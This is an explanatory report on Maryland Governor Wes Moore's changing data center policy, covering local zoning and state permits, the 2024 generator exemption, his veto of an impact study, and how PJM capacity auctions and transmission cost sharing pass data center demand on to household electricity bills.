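# Governor Wes Moore's Change of Course on Data Centers in Maryland

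## What is a data center, and who decides whether Maryland gets one?

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services. Bank records, streaming video, email and artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots all depend on them. Maryland has few data centers, but plans for more have started a statewide political argument, and Governor Wes Moore is at the center of it. Moore, a Democrat, courted the industry in his first years in office. On September 23, 2026, he signed an executive order that puts large new data centers under state review. Ramirez (2026), in *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*, reported that he would also work with the General Assembly, the state legislature, to repeal a tax exemption dating from 2020. Whether this is a change of course depends partly on what a Maryland governor can do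 about data centers, since others make most of the decisions.

The computers need electricity to run, and the equipment that cools them needs more electricity and often water. AI has raised the demand for all of it. Companies train a large AI model by running thousands of specialized chips side by side for weeks or months, and the finished model needs more computation for each answer it gives. The biggest sites are called "hyperscale". Cleanview, a commercial tracker, uses the word in its running count, *Data centers in Maryland*, for a campus built for one of the largest cloud and AI companies, usually drawing hundreds of megawatts. Cleanview does not separate AI campuses from others because most new ones can do both kinds of work, so its figures cannot show how much of Maryland's data center construction is due to AI.

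A megawatt (MW) is a million watts of electric power, and a data center's megawatt figure is normally the most it can draw at one time. An American home uses a little over one kilowatt on average over the year, so a megawatt is about what 800 homes use. Amazon plans four buildings in Frederick County with a combined demand of 300 MW, according to *Quantum Frederick, Frederick County, MD*, a profile of the site by the environmental group Nature Forward. That would equal the average use of about 240,000 homes. The comparison is rough because a data center does not always run at its maximum and homes draw far more than their average on a hot afternoon.

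### Maryland's data centers

No government keeps a list of data centers, and counts vary depending on what they include. Cleanview counts whole buildings, with a focus on large ones. On November 15, 2026, it listed six operating, eight under construction and ten planned in Maryland, for a total of 24 on nine campuses. Other directories also count single rooms that a company rents in a shared building, so their totals are higher. The BayNet's *Prince George's County Pauses Data Center Development Amid Growing Debate*, a local news report, gave a figure of fewer than 50 operating in Maryland, compared with several hundred in Northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration in the world.

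By any count, Virginia has far more data centers than nearby states. Cleanview lists 255 campuses in Virginia, 60 in Pennsylvania and nine in Maryland, the same number as in West Virginia. Virginia's cluster also gives developers a reason to consider Maryland, because it is close by. Angie McCarthy of Nature Forward told the news site Maryland Matters that access to Virginia's fiber-optic cables makes Maryland "a prime spot" (Condon, 2026, *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland*). The proposed sites Condon lists include a vacant Social Security building in Baltimore County, a former power plant in Montgomery County and an old mall site in Prince George's County.

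Proposals have spread much more widely than construction. All eight buildings under construction in mid-November were in Frederick County. The county has the state's only large-scale data center development, according to *How data centers came to dominate politics in Maryland's purplest county* (Willis, 2026).

That development stands on the old Eastalco works near Adamstown, south of the city of Frederick. Alcoa made aluminum there from 1969 until 2005 and permanently closed the plant in 2010. Frederick County's *Critical Digital Infrastructure Overlay Zone* (2025) records that Quantum Maryland bought the property, 2,122 acres or a little over three square miles, in 2021. The site is now called Eastalco for its history, Quantum Frederick for the project, or the Catellus campus after the firm that manages it. The business plan is for Catellus to supply land, power and water to companies that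 buy or lease parcels and build their own data centers, with a 40-mile fiber-optic loop connecting them to Northern Virginia.

Nature Forward puts the planned demand of the whole campus at 2,400 MW, more than the combined average use in 2024 of Montgomery and Prince George's counties, Maryland's two most populous. By the rule of thumb above, that is the average use of nearly two million homes. The only published figures for individual projects are 300 MW for Amazon and 260 MW for another builder, Aligned Data Centers. A third company, Rowan, has two further parcels that Nature Forward expects to need at least 100 MW each. Together these come to about a third of the total. Nature Forward found nothing operating at the site in June 2026, but by November Cleanview listed the Amazon campus, under the name Rowan Bauxite I, as the largest one operating in the state.

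The smelter left contamination behind, including cyanide and fluoride that investigators found in the groundwater in 1983. The state treats the property as a brownfield, meaning former industrial land where pollution complicates reuse. According to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Frederick Data Center Sampling/Reports*, the property does not reach the level of a federal Superfund site, but a legal covenant restricts part of it and the state oversees the cleanup of that part.

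### The path of a proposal

Local zoning is generally the first step for any data center, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment. If a company wants to build one on a field in Frederick County, for example, the county's zoning map sets which uses are allowed on that land. If the map does not already allow a data center there, the county may change the map or require a special exception or a conditional use permit, often with a public hearing.

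Frederick County narrowed the choice further in December 2025, when its council approved an overlay zone, a second layer of rules on top of the ordinary zoning. The overlay confines data centers to about 2,615 acres around Eastalco, or 0.61% of the county. Owners inside it can keep using their land as before. Those with industrial zoning may pursue a data center, while those with agricultural zoning must first request rezoning. The planning commission makes a recommendation, and the county council decides. Frederick County says the council has no obligation to agree, and the council has refused before. In May 2023 it turned down industrial zoning for Windridge, 222 acres beside an industrial park, partly because the neighborhood had not physically changed and new owners and new rules at Eastalco were only "paper change". The map that accompanied the overlay later took the same land out of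 agricultural zoning.

Frederick County voters will not get to vote on the overlay. Opponents gathered more than 21,000 signatures to put it on the November 2026 ballot, and developers sued. A judge agreed with the developers that an ordinance is not a law subject to referendum under the county's charter (Law360, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). The state's highest court upheld the ruling in June (Key, 2026, *Maryland Supreme Court Upholds Decision Blocking Frederick County Data Center Referendum*).

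Even with the right zoning, our company needs approval for what it will build. County reviewers look at how it divides the land, where the buildings go, whether roads, water and sewers have enough capacity, and how much noise and vibration the machinery will make. An industry flow chart, Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning, 9 to 12 for a sketch plan if the county wants one, 12 to 18 for the preliminary plan, 6 to 9 for the site plan, 6 to 9 for engineering plans, and a few months for grading and building permits. If the stages ran one after another, the whole local process would take between four and almost six and a half years. A site that already has the right zoning saves the first year or two, which is part of the appeal of an old smelter.

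State permits come next, and they deal more with pollution than with whether the project is a good idea. A builder needs stormwater and dust controls, as on any large construction site. A data center that draws its own cooling water needs a state permit that limits withdrawals, though it can buy water from a county system instead. The permit that attracts the most attention covers the backup diesel generators that keep the computers running when the grid fails. The Maryland Department of the Environment must hold a local meeting and take public comments before it approves a generator permit.

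In March 2026 the department approved an air permit for 99 diesel generators at Amazon's project, as announced in Maryland Department of the Environment's *Maryland Department of Environment Approves Air Permit for Frederick Data Center* (2026). Amazon may run them in emergencies and for testing and maintenance, but not as the main source of power or for demand response, an arrangement in which large customers cut their use of the grid when supplies are tight. The company must certify its emissions every year, inspectors can arrive unannounced, and both Amazon and the public could appeal the decision in court. The process offers little to a resident who objects to the data center itself, because the department reviews whether the generators meet the air pollution rules.

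To get electricity, the company applies to the local utility and makes financial commitments to it. The utility works with PJM, the organization that runs the electricity grid and wholesale power market for Maryland and all or part of a dozen other states, to study whether the utility's lines and substations can carry the new load. The Public Service Commission (PSC), the state agency that regulates Maryland's utilities, supervises this process. In testimony on a 2026 bill, the PSC asked legislators to make clear that it oversees and approves the utilities' procedures but does not manage the queue of customers waiting to connect.

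Connecting data centers to the grid affects people who don't live near one, because ratepayers (anyone who pays a utility bill) have traditionally shared the cost of expanding the grid. A 2026 state law, the Utility RELIEF Act, requires large users to pay for the upgrades needed to connect them and to register with the PSC, as The Daily Record (2026) reported. However, state law governs only part of the bill. PJM also holds capacity auctions, in which power plants sell a promise to be available at times of peak demand, and a federal regulator has the final say on PJM's rules.

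The PSC has much more authority if the company wants to generate its own power. According to Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *The Maryland Certificate of Public Convenience and Necessity*, nobody may build a generating station in Maryland, or an overhead line designed for more than 69,000 volts, without a certificate from the PSC, which takes public comment and holds a hearing on each proposal. Maryland Department of Planning's *Solar Facility Siting Guidance*, written with solar farms in mind, notes that only the PSC, not local zoning, can approve generation facilities. A county could therefore refuse a data center but not a power plant meant to serve one.

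The data center itself needs no such certificate. State Senator Katie Fry Hester said in January 2026 that she was drafting a bill to require one for data centers above a certain size, but the legislature required only registration.

### County, legislature and governor

Counties can therefore stop a project outright, and several have used that power. Harford is the only county to have banned data centers permanently, according to *How 2 political outsiders led the push* (Bansil, 2026). Others have chosen a moratorium, a temporary halt to accepting or approving applications. In June, Montgomery County (2026) announced a six-month moratorium on both accepting and processing permit applications. Moratoriums usually leave earlier approvals in place. Frederick's pause on new development does not affect authorized construction, and the county had already accepted applications covering nearly 1,300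 acres, according to WCBM's *Maryland data center debate intensifies as local rules diverge* (2026).

One problem with leaving so much to counties is that a county that approves a very large data center collects the property tax, while the new power lines may raise electricity bills far outside its borders. Dave Arndt, a climate campaigner, made this complaint to Condon, who found no cohesive state policy on data centers at the start of 2026. Moore nonetheless told a conference of county officials in August that local governments should have the final say on projects, according to *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Puts Local Approval First* (2026), a post on Conduit Street, the blog of the counties' association.

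The General Assembly writes Maryland's tax code and the statutes that govern utilities, and it can overrule local choices. The Utility RELIEF Act, for example, bars data centers from districts in Baltimore City that use future property tax growth to finance development. The act also lowered the threshold for a "large load" customer from 100 MW to 25 MW. *End of Session Data Center Policy Review* (2026), a summary by the industry group Data Center Alliance of Maryland, counts nearly 30 data center bills in the 2026 session. One would have imposed a statewide moratorium and another would have repealed the tax exemption, but neither got out of committee. The next regular session begins in January 2027, so the repeal that Moore now wants cannot come before then.

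Moore can, on his own, instruct the agencies that answer to him. He can do this through an executive order, which is binding on those agencies but cannot change a statute. In December 2025 he used one to streamline state procedures for companies that want to build power plants, and conceded that it would not lower bills in the short term. "No governor can lower prices," he said, as quoted in Maryland Matters' *Moore signs energy executive order*. According to *Moore Signs Executive Order Setting New Rules for Maryland Data Centers* (Gibson, 2026), his September 2026 order sets up a state task force to review projects of 25 MW or more when developers seek state permits, incentives or other support, but local governments keep the final say.

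A governor can also veto bills, although the legislature can override the veto. In December 2025, it overrode Moore's veto of a bill for a study of data centers' effects on the state. A governor can propose bills as well. Until 2024, diesel backup generators above 2 MW counted as generating stations and needed the PSC's certificate. Moore's administration asked the legislature to exempt them, and it agreed.

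## How did Moore try to attract data centers before 2026?

Moore's main contribution to the industry was the exemption for backup generators, which came out of a dispute in 2023, his first year in office. Data centers already had the 2020 sales tax exemption, but developers complained that getting the PSC's approval for their generators was slow and uncertain.

### The dispute over 168 generators

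In May 2023 Aligned, which planned four buildings on the old Eastalco site, asked the PSC to let it install 168 diesel generators of 3 MW each. Together they could produce 504 MW, as much as a large power plant. Without an exemption, Aligned would need the same certificate as a power plant, and the PSC would have to consider recommendations from county and state agencies and weigh the effects on the electric system, the environment and the economy. Aligned expected this process to delay the project by a year.

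Under state law, generators of 2 MW or less did not need the certificate, and the owner of an on-site plant of up to 70 MW could apply for an exemption. Aligned's generators were 3 MW each but 504 MW in total, so its request depended on whether the PSC applied the 70 MW limit to each generator or to all of them together.

The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order No. 90830* (2023) records Aligned's argument that the generators were electrically independent and would all run only if the site lost power completely. Aligned counted six outages in the previous three years, four of them shorter than five minutes. The commission's technical staff recommended approval. The Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents utility customers, replied that the generators were one large plant because Aligned had designed them to start as a group in a blackout. The Sierra Club and other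 environmental groups also opposed the exemption. The commissioners agreed with the opponents. Otherwise, a developer could have avoided the 70 MW limit by dividing any plant into small enough pieces.

The PSC refused the exemption on August 2, 2023. Moore then wrote a letter stressing the need for timely and efficient decisions, and Aligned attached it to its request for a rehearing. On October 10 the PSC offered to let Aligned install up to 70 MW right away while it sought a certificate for the rest, as long as it bought renewable energy credits to match the diesel power, a condition Aligned had suggested. This was 4 MW less than Aligned needed for even the first stage of its first building, which called for 24 generators of 3 MW and one of 2 MW. Aligned's lawyer told the PSC on October 25 that the company would not go ahead (Powell, 2023, *Letter Rejecting Provisional Order*).

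Moore had appointed three of the five commissioners, according to Maryland Matters' *Centers of controversy*, but he criticized their decision and promised to change the law. "Projects that diversify our economy and drive growth are what we need in Maryland," he said in a statement quoted in Conduit Street's *Governor Moore "Disappointed" in PSC Data Center Decision, Working on Legislative Remedy* (2023). In December he told a conference of county officials that he would make Maryland "the best place for businesses to invest in data center infrastructure."

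Moore's administration was less enthusiastic about putting conditions on the industry. State Senator Karen Lewis Young, a Democrat from Frederick County, was preparing a bill to require data centers to get 60% of their energy from renewable sources by 2027 and all of it by 2040. A senior Moore aide attended her briefing for the Department of the Environment. Lewis Young told Maryland Matters that the aide showed "some concern if not outright displeasure".

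### The 2024 generator law

Moore's administration introduced the Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act in January 2024. The bill exempted backup generators from Public Service Commission review, regardless of their size or how many a company installed.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act of 2024* (2024) sets four conditions for the exemption. The generators may run only for emergency backup, testing and maintenance, and they must have equipment that stops electricity from flowing to the grid. They must also be subject to a construction permit from the Department of the Environment and be at a "critical infrastructure" facility that follows the rules on noise and testing hours. The act counts both data centers and hospitals as critical infrastructure. The exemption covers any combination of generators that meet the conditions, so Aligned no longer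 had to win the argument about counting them separately.

In return, the law requires owners to tell the Department of the Environment each year when each generator ran, for how long and why. The department must make the reports public unless it finds a security risk. After certain other distributions, the law also sends the state's energy fund 15% of the remaining corporate income tax from qualifying data centers operating in 2026 or later.

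Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the PSC's review added anything. In a letter to the Senate committee handling the bill, Moore's office called the PSC's 2023 decision an example of "redundant regulatory barriers". The PSC's record gives this some support, because state officials had told the commissioners that the air quality review was practically the same with or without a certificate, and that the Department of the Environment would evaluate all 504 MW as a whole.

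But the certificate process covered more than air quality. The PSC had said it would still require Aligned to consider alternatives to diesel, and that fuel storage, waste disposal and noise deserved review. Counties also had a formal role in the process. The official analysis of the bill, the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024), warned that some counties might need to hire engineers or write their own noise limits once developers could bypass the process.

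More than a dozen environmental and conservation groups objected to the bill in testimony, according to Inside Climate News' *Controversial Maryland Data Center Bill Tests Governor's Climate Credentials, Environmentalists Say* (2024). The Sierra Club pointed to the particles and nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust, which can cause or worsen lung disease. Others warned that a concentration of data centers would strain the grid and make the state's climate targets harder to meet. The Maryland League of Conservation Voters had endorsed Moore mainly for his climate agenda, and its director, Kim Coble, complained that his administration's only environmental bill that year would increase emissions.

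The groups asked legislators to limit use of the generators to one hour a month, except during power outages. They also wanted the PSC to study the industry's effects and legislators to restrict the critical infrastructure label to facilities needed for public health and safety. The final law includes none of these proposals.

The bill had broad support elsewhere. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2024) lists labor unions, chambers of commerce, the counties' association and the hospital association in favor. The Senate first passed the bill 43–3. After the House amended it, the final votes were 134–0 in the House and 42–0 in the Senate, according to the Maryland General Assembly's record. Senator Katie Fry Hester, who would draft a bill in 2026 to require PSC certificates for large data centers, voted for the exemption in committee.

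Moore signed the act on May 9, 2024, at a ceremony in Annapolis. "This bill is going to supercharge the data center industry in our state," he said, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. He added that it would "unleash more economic potential" and create well-paid union jobs. *Maryland Reboots Data Center Business with New Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act* (2024), in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, quotes him as saying "in Maryland" instead of "in our state". Moore was talking about the generator bill, but "supercharge" has since become shorthand for his whole approach to the industry, as in the headline of Willis and Wintrode's October 2026 article, *Moore wanted to 'supercharge' Maryland data centers. Now he's changing course*.

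In Frederick County, the law quickly had the effect Moore wanted. Aligned came back and applied for an air permit on July 1, 2024, the day the law took effect. It asked for the same 168 generators, plus four smaller ones. According to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application* (2025), the department held two public meetings in Adamstown and issued the permit effective January 30, 2025, seven months after the application.

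The permit limits the campus to less than 25 tons of nitrogen oxides in any 12-month period, although emissions during a power emergency do not count. When residents raised broader concerns, the department told them that local governments handle noise and that it does not add together the emissions of unrelated data centers in the same area. Other companies were planning their own generators on the former smelter site, so the department's response did not address how much pollution the whole development might produce.

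### Moore's economic argument

Moore argued that Maryland needed faster growth and that data centers were an industry it could realistically attract. In a letter on the generator bill, reported by Inside Climate News, his office said that the state's economy had underperformed for a decade and that unpredictable regulation was discouraging investment. New technology businesses would bring in millions of dollars for the state and local governments. His office also presented the bill as a way to compete with Virginia and other neighbors, writing in *The Moore-Miller Administration is Making Maryland More Competitive* that it would ensure that the region's growing data center industry "locates in Maryland rather than in neighboring states".

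Moore's office denied that this meant giving up on the environment. A spokesman told Inside Climate News that the state could become cleaner while preparing for "the cyber challenges ahead", and that data centers would have to meet the same emissions standards as other facilities that need air permits.

The industry supplied many of the figures behind the economic case. A study for the Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, estimated that an 800,000-square-foot data center would support 5,000 jobs during construction and 500 afterward. It also estimated that the state would collect $18 million a year in tax revenue during construction and $14 million a year once the center was running. For the Frederick County campus, officials expected tens of thousands of construction jobs but perhaps only 1,500 permanent ones. Most of the jobs would therefore end with construction, though a campus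 with many buildings can take years to build.

This helps explain why construction unions were among Moore's allies. A member of the electrical workers' union wrote in Center Maryland's *Building Data Centers and Maryland's Future* that thousands of Marylanders commuted to Virginia each morning to work on its data centers. He credited Moore and the legislature with bringing such work closer to home.

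The tax revenue would last longer than the construction jobs. Anirban Basu, the economist whose firm produced the Tech Council study, told a business panel that data centers add to the tax base without creating much demand for public services. They don't bring children who need schools, for example, as a new housing development does. That was attractive to a state with a $3 billion deficit in 2025, although Maryland was also giving up revenue through the sales tax exemption it offered to data centers.

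Some Democrats thought this left out too much. In September 2024, Maryland's senior U.S. senator, Ben Cardin, wrote to Moore objecting to policies that encouraged data centers. Cardin (2024) accepted that the industry was valuable for innovation and growth, but did not think state policy balanced its benefits against the harm to ratepayers, the environment and an "already overburdened grid".

### The veto of the data center study

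In 2025 Lewis Young and Justin Ready, a Republican senator, sponsored a bill requiring state agencies and the University of Maryland's business school to study how data centers would affect the state's environment, energy and economy. The study was due in September 2026. The Senate passed the bill 46–0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report*. Moore vetoed it in May.

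Wilson (2025) reported in The Baltimore Sun that Moore, in his veto letter, objected to "expensive and labor intensive studies," called the legislature's habit of ordering them a burden on state government, and said that waiting for reports had sometimes delayed action. Legislative analysts had estimated that the data center study would cost $502,000, less than 0.02% of a $3 billion deficit. But Moore objected to the combined cost of many such studies, and he vetoed two others at the same time, one on young people's use of technology and one on the cost of greenhouse gas emissions.

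Axios' *Maryland becomes new data center battleground as demand soars* (2025) listed the veto among Moore's "industry-friendly moves". The veto did spare the industry an official examination, but it is weak evidence that he was trying to protect data centers, because he rejected two unrelated studies for the same reason. That month he also signed an energy law with a provision the industry might not have chosen. Condon reported that it required utilities to create separate rates for very large customers such as data centers, with the stated aim of protecting households from the financial risks of connecting them. However, cost was not always decisive for Moore, who later found money for the greenhouse gas study, days before legislators met to reconsider his vetoes.

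The legislature overrode Moore's veto of the data center study on December 16, 2025, by 111–24 in the House and 44–0 in the Senate, more than the three-fifths required in each chamber. Some of those who sided with Moore wanted tougher rules. Matthew Morgan, the Republican who chaired the House Freedom Caucus, planned a bill to make data centers produce their own power and thought a study would give legislators a reason to put off a decision.

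Lewis Young told Wilson that data center expansion had been mainly in Frederick County in May, but by December companies were also considering sites in Baltimore, Montgomery and Prince George's counties. She thought Moore might not have vetoed the bill if he had been deciding in December. Asked about this, Moore's team sent a statement in which he disagreed with the decision to override some of his vetoes but respected the legislature's right to do so.

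### The December 2025 energy order

Three days after the override, Moore signed his executive order on energy. The Banner reported that the order seemed to "partly overlap" with two of the bills legislators had just revived: the data center study and a bill creating a state energy planning office.

The order set up two bodies whose roles overlapped with the planning office's. A subcabinet of department heads would coordinate energy policy, and an advisory council had seats for utilities, consumer advocates, environmental groups and large users of electricity. According to *Moore signs energy executive order, aiming to attract power developers to Maryland* (Condon, 2025), Moore preferred this arrangement because the planning office would have relied on money from utilities, and so from their customers, while the subcabinet and council could use existing state funds.

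The order overlaps much less with the data center study. Its text, *Building an Affordable and Reliable Energy Future* (Moore, 2025), never mentions data centers. It gave the Maryland Energy Administration until January 16, 2026, to recommend ways to limit the effect of the state's energy plan on electricity rates, and it gave the advisory council 180 days to identify the most urgent problems with cost and reliability. It also called for reviews of help for low-income customers, technology for getting more out of existing power lines, and state land where new lines could go. The council could have looked at demand from data centers, but the order did not ask anyone to assess the industry's effects on the environment or the economy, which the study had to cover as well as energy.

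The order was mostly about increasing the supply of electricity. It warned that demand could exceed the required supply as early as 2027, and it directed agencies to publish a list of suitable sites for energy projects by November 2027, starting with places like old industrial land and closed mines. State officials would then offer developers grants, financing and technical help. More power plants could ease the pressure on households, but they would also make it easier to connect new data centers, so the order did not conflict with Moore's efforts to attract them.

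Moore's public statements had become more guarded by this time. At a news conference around the end of 2025, he rejected what he called a "false choice" between letting big technology companies do whatever they wanted and refusing economic development. Condon reported that Moore wanted state officials to work with residents, local governments and environmental groups on each proposal, and wanted data centers to bring their own power generation. A few months earlier, Moore's office had told The Banner that he "has always maintained" that the industry should grow responsibly and without burdening families or small businesses. His office had indeed defended the generator bill in 2024 by pointing to the state's emissions standards, but that law did not require data centers to generate their own everyday power, which Moore now wanted.

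## Do data centers raise Marylanders' electricity bills?

Data centers raise electricity bills in Maryland, but they account for only part of the increase since 2020. Most of the data centers responsible are in other states or not yet built. Maryland shares a grid with Virginia, so demand from a data center in Northern Virginia can raise a Baltimore family's bill through PJM's capacity auctions and the rules for sharing the cost of new power lines.

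### How a capacity auction works

In PJM's capacity auctions, power plants earn money for being available, on top of what they get for the electricity they generate. Each auction covers a "delivery year" that starts in June. PJM normally holds the auction three years ahead, but it has held recent ones closer to the delivery year.

PJM starts by forecasting the highest demand of the year, including demand from data centers that utilities expect to connect. It then adds a reserve in case plants break down or demand exceeds the forecast. The reserve is meant to limit power shortages to no more than one in ten years. For the year starting in June 2028, PJM calculated that this would take a 20% reserve.

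PJM then works out how much it will pay for different amounts of capacity, with a higher price when supply is short. Power plant owners name the price they want. PJM counts each plant at less than its full output because it might fail when the grid is most strained. Large customers can also offer to cut their use at peak times. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has the capacity it is willing to buy. Every seller gets the same price, which depends on the offers at the margin, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

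A small increase in demand can therefore be expensive. Suppose PJM can buy 100 MW of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, but it needs one more megawatt and the cheapest remaining plant offers its capacity at $150. PJM pays $150 for each of the 101 MW, so its daily bill rises from $10,000 to $15,150. The new customer pays for its own megawatt, but everyone else now pays 50% more for the capacity they already needed.

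Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for capacity according to how much their customers use when demand peaks, and they pass the cost on. Some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts, which protect them from the auction price.

### What the auctions cost a household

In July 2026, PJM bought capacity for the year starting in June 2028 at $325 per megawatt per day. At that price, the capacity was worth a total of $16.4 billion, according to PJM (2026).

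A household's yearly cost is the price per megawatt-day, times its share of peak demand in megawatts, times 365. If a house with air conditioning uses 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) at the peak, its cost is $325 × 0.003 × 365, or about $356 a year, nearly $30 a month.

The table applies the same formula to earlier auctions, using the regional prices in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The costs are approximate because the formula leaves out some smaller adjustments.

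| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost for a household using 3 kW at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | $180 |
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | $84 |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $55 |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $356 |

The latest price is 11 times the 2024/25 price, but that was an unusually cheap year. The price has about doubled since 2018/19. Some Marylanders may have paid more than the regional price. PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* lists the Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) territory among the areas that PJM modeled separately, which allows a higher price where power lines cannot bring in enough electricity from elsewhere. In the July 2026 auction, every area had the same price.

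That price was also the highest PJM could pay under a cap that the governors of its states, including Moore, had negotiated after the jump in 2025/26. PJM estimates that the July auction would have reached nearly $555 without the cap, according to a Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) filing to the PSC. The household in the example would then have paid about $608 a year instead of $356. The state's energy agency credits the cap with saving ratepayers $13.3 billion in that auction.

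PJM warns that the cap can discourage investment in the power plants that would relieve the shortage. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), PJM's regulator, has extended the cap to the auction for the 2029/30 delivery year, which PJM scheduled for December 2026.

### How much of the cost is due to data centers?

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much less each auction would have cost without demand from data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the July 2026 total. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

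For the household in the example, 38% of the yearly cost is about $135. If the data centers open as planned, they should add less than that to the household's bill, because part of the $6.3 billion pays for capacity that the data centers themselves will use.

Customers can pay for data centers that are never built, because the auction price reflects forecast demand. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones that did not exist yet, Utility Dive reported. Many of these may not open. PJM expected nearly 5,100 MW of additional data center demand for that auction's delivery year, but Condon reported concern that PJM was counting some of it more than once, because developers often talk to several power companies about the same project.

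High prices should eventually attract new power plants, which would bring prices down, but so far they have attracted few. The July auction bought only 525 MW from new plants and expansions of existing ones, less than 0.4% of the total. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), investors are holding back because they do not know how much data center demand will materialize or how PJM will change its rules.

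Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in the model cost residents of PJM's region $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they consider the auction's design the main reason for higher bills. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on data centers and the grid. They and the monitor could both be right, because even if PJM buys more capacity than it needs, growing demand from data centers still raises the price of all of it.

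### Other reasons for higher bills

Maryland's residential electricity rates had risen 44% since 2020 by the time Moore signed his energy order in December 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of Maryland's *Governor Moore Signs Executive Order to Lower Energy Costs*. Higher capacity auction prices affected only the last part of that period, because the regional price was lower in 2024/25 than in 2020/21 and did not jump to $269.92 until June 2025.

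Many of the complaints that year were about bills from the previous winter. A BGE spokesperson attributed those bills to an increase in the utility's own rates in January 2025, more expensive natural gas, and higher charges for EmPOWER Maryland, the state's energy efficiency program (CBS News' *Executive order signed by Maryland Gov. Moore aims to lower energy costs*). BGE has an interest in how customers see its rates, but none of the reasons it gave has much to do with data centers.

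Republicans in the legislature blame Democratic energy policy. House Minority Leader Jason Buckel told CBS that ratepayers were subsidizing expensive clean energy projects. Senate Minority Leader Steve Hershey said the state needed natural gas and other plants that can run at any time, because wind and solar were not enough. More reliable power plants of any kind would help with the capacity shortage. But Maryland's policies alone cannot explain why the capacity price rose across the whole PJM region, which includes states with very different energy policies.

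The case against data centers has strengthened since June 2025. Utility Dive reports that the wholesale cost of power in PJM rose 54% in 2025, to $67 billion. That total includes more than capacity costs, and Bowring says data centers have also raised the cost of electricity itself and of the transmission system.

### Sharing the cost of power lines

Transmission lines carry electricity over long distances at high voltage. When PJM decides the region needs a new line, it divides the cost among its utility areas, and customers pay their area's share over decades.

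For lines of 500 kilovolts or more, PJM divides half the cost according to each area's share of total demand and the other half according to a computer analysis of where the electricity on the line will go. The usual argument for spreading costs this way is that a large line makes the whole grid more reliable. But this method also means that Marylanders help pay for a line even when PJM needs it mainly because of data centers in Virginia, Ohio or Illinois.

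In May 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked FERC to change these rules. Its *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules* (2026) says PJM had advanced $22 billion of transmission projects in three years, overwhelmingly to serve data centers, and had assigned $2 billion of that to Maryland. The office expects this to add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years, including $823 million for residential customers. The average household would pay about $345 more over the decade, or just under $3 a month.

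This transmission cost is much less than the capacity cost in the example, but it will last longer. A capacity price applies for one year, while customers keep paying for a transmission line long after it opens. They may also end up paying for a line they don't need. People's Counsel David Lapp argues that utilities profit from building transmission whether or not the expected data centers arrive.

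The office wants PJM to charge the areas where the data centers are, or FERC to charge the data centers directly. The $2 billion figure is part of a legal complaint and depends on the office's view that the projects bring Maryland little benefit. Even if the true cost is lower, Maryland cannot recover it from data centers in Virginia by changing its own utility rates.

### Can a data center lower other people's bills?

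Supporters of data centers reply that large customers can help pay fixed costs. A utility has to maintain its poles, wires and substations however much electricity passes through them. If a data center contributes to those costs, other customers may pay less.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network. A new data center needs another $5 million of equipment a year and pays the utility $15 million. The other customers would then cover $90 million instead of $100 million. But if the data center needs $25 million of equipment and still pays $15 million, the other customers would cover $110 million. The effect on their bills depends on whether the data center pays more than it costs to serve, and on whether it stays. If a utility builds a substation for a company that leaves after five years, it has to recover the remaining cost from someone else.

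The argument is weaker for capacity. Existing power lines may have room for another customer, but PJM is already short of power plants. A data center can reduce this problem by using less electricity when demand is highest. Lorig Charkoudian, a Democratic state delegate from Montgomery County, told Condon that she was mainly concerned about the roughly 100 hours a year when data centers would drive up costs. During those hours, a data center could postpone some work, use batteries, or reduce its need for cooling by chilling its equipment in advance. It would then need less capacity but still help pay for the network all year.

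Which case applies in Maryland depends on the projects and the rates they pay. The study that the legislature ordered over Moore's veto was due to report on the industry's energy effects in September 2026.

### What the Utility RELIEF Act changes

The Utility RELIEF Act is Maryland's main attempt to make data centers pay their own costs. Moore signed it on May 12, 2026 (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, *2026 Utility RELIEF Act*, 2026). It builds on the 2025 law that required utilities to create separate rates for very large customers.

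Those rates now apply to more data centers. The new law lowers the size threshold to 25 MW and the required load factor (a customer's average use as a share of its maximum) from 80% to 60%. Data centers usually run day and night, so most of the large ones should qualify.

When the PSC reviews a utility's rates for these customers, it must consider whether those rates cover the costs the customers cause, including capacity and transmission costs. But the law lets the PSC decide which costs a data center has caused. The Data Center Alliance of Maryland welcomed this flexibility as an alternative to setting the costs by statute. Households may get strong protection or very little, depending on what the PSC decides.

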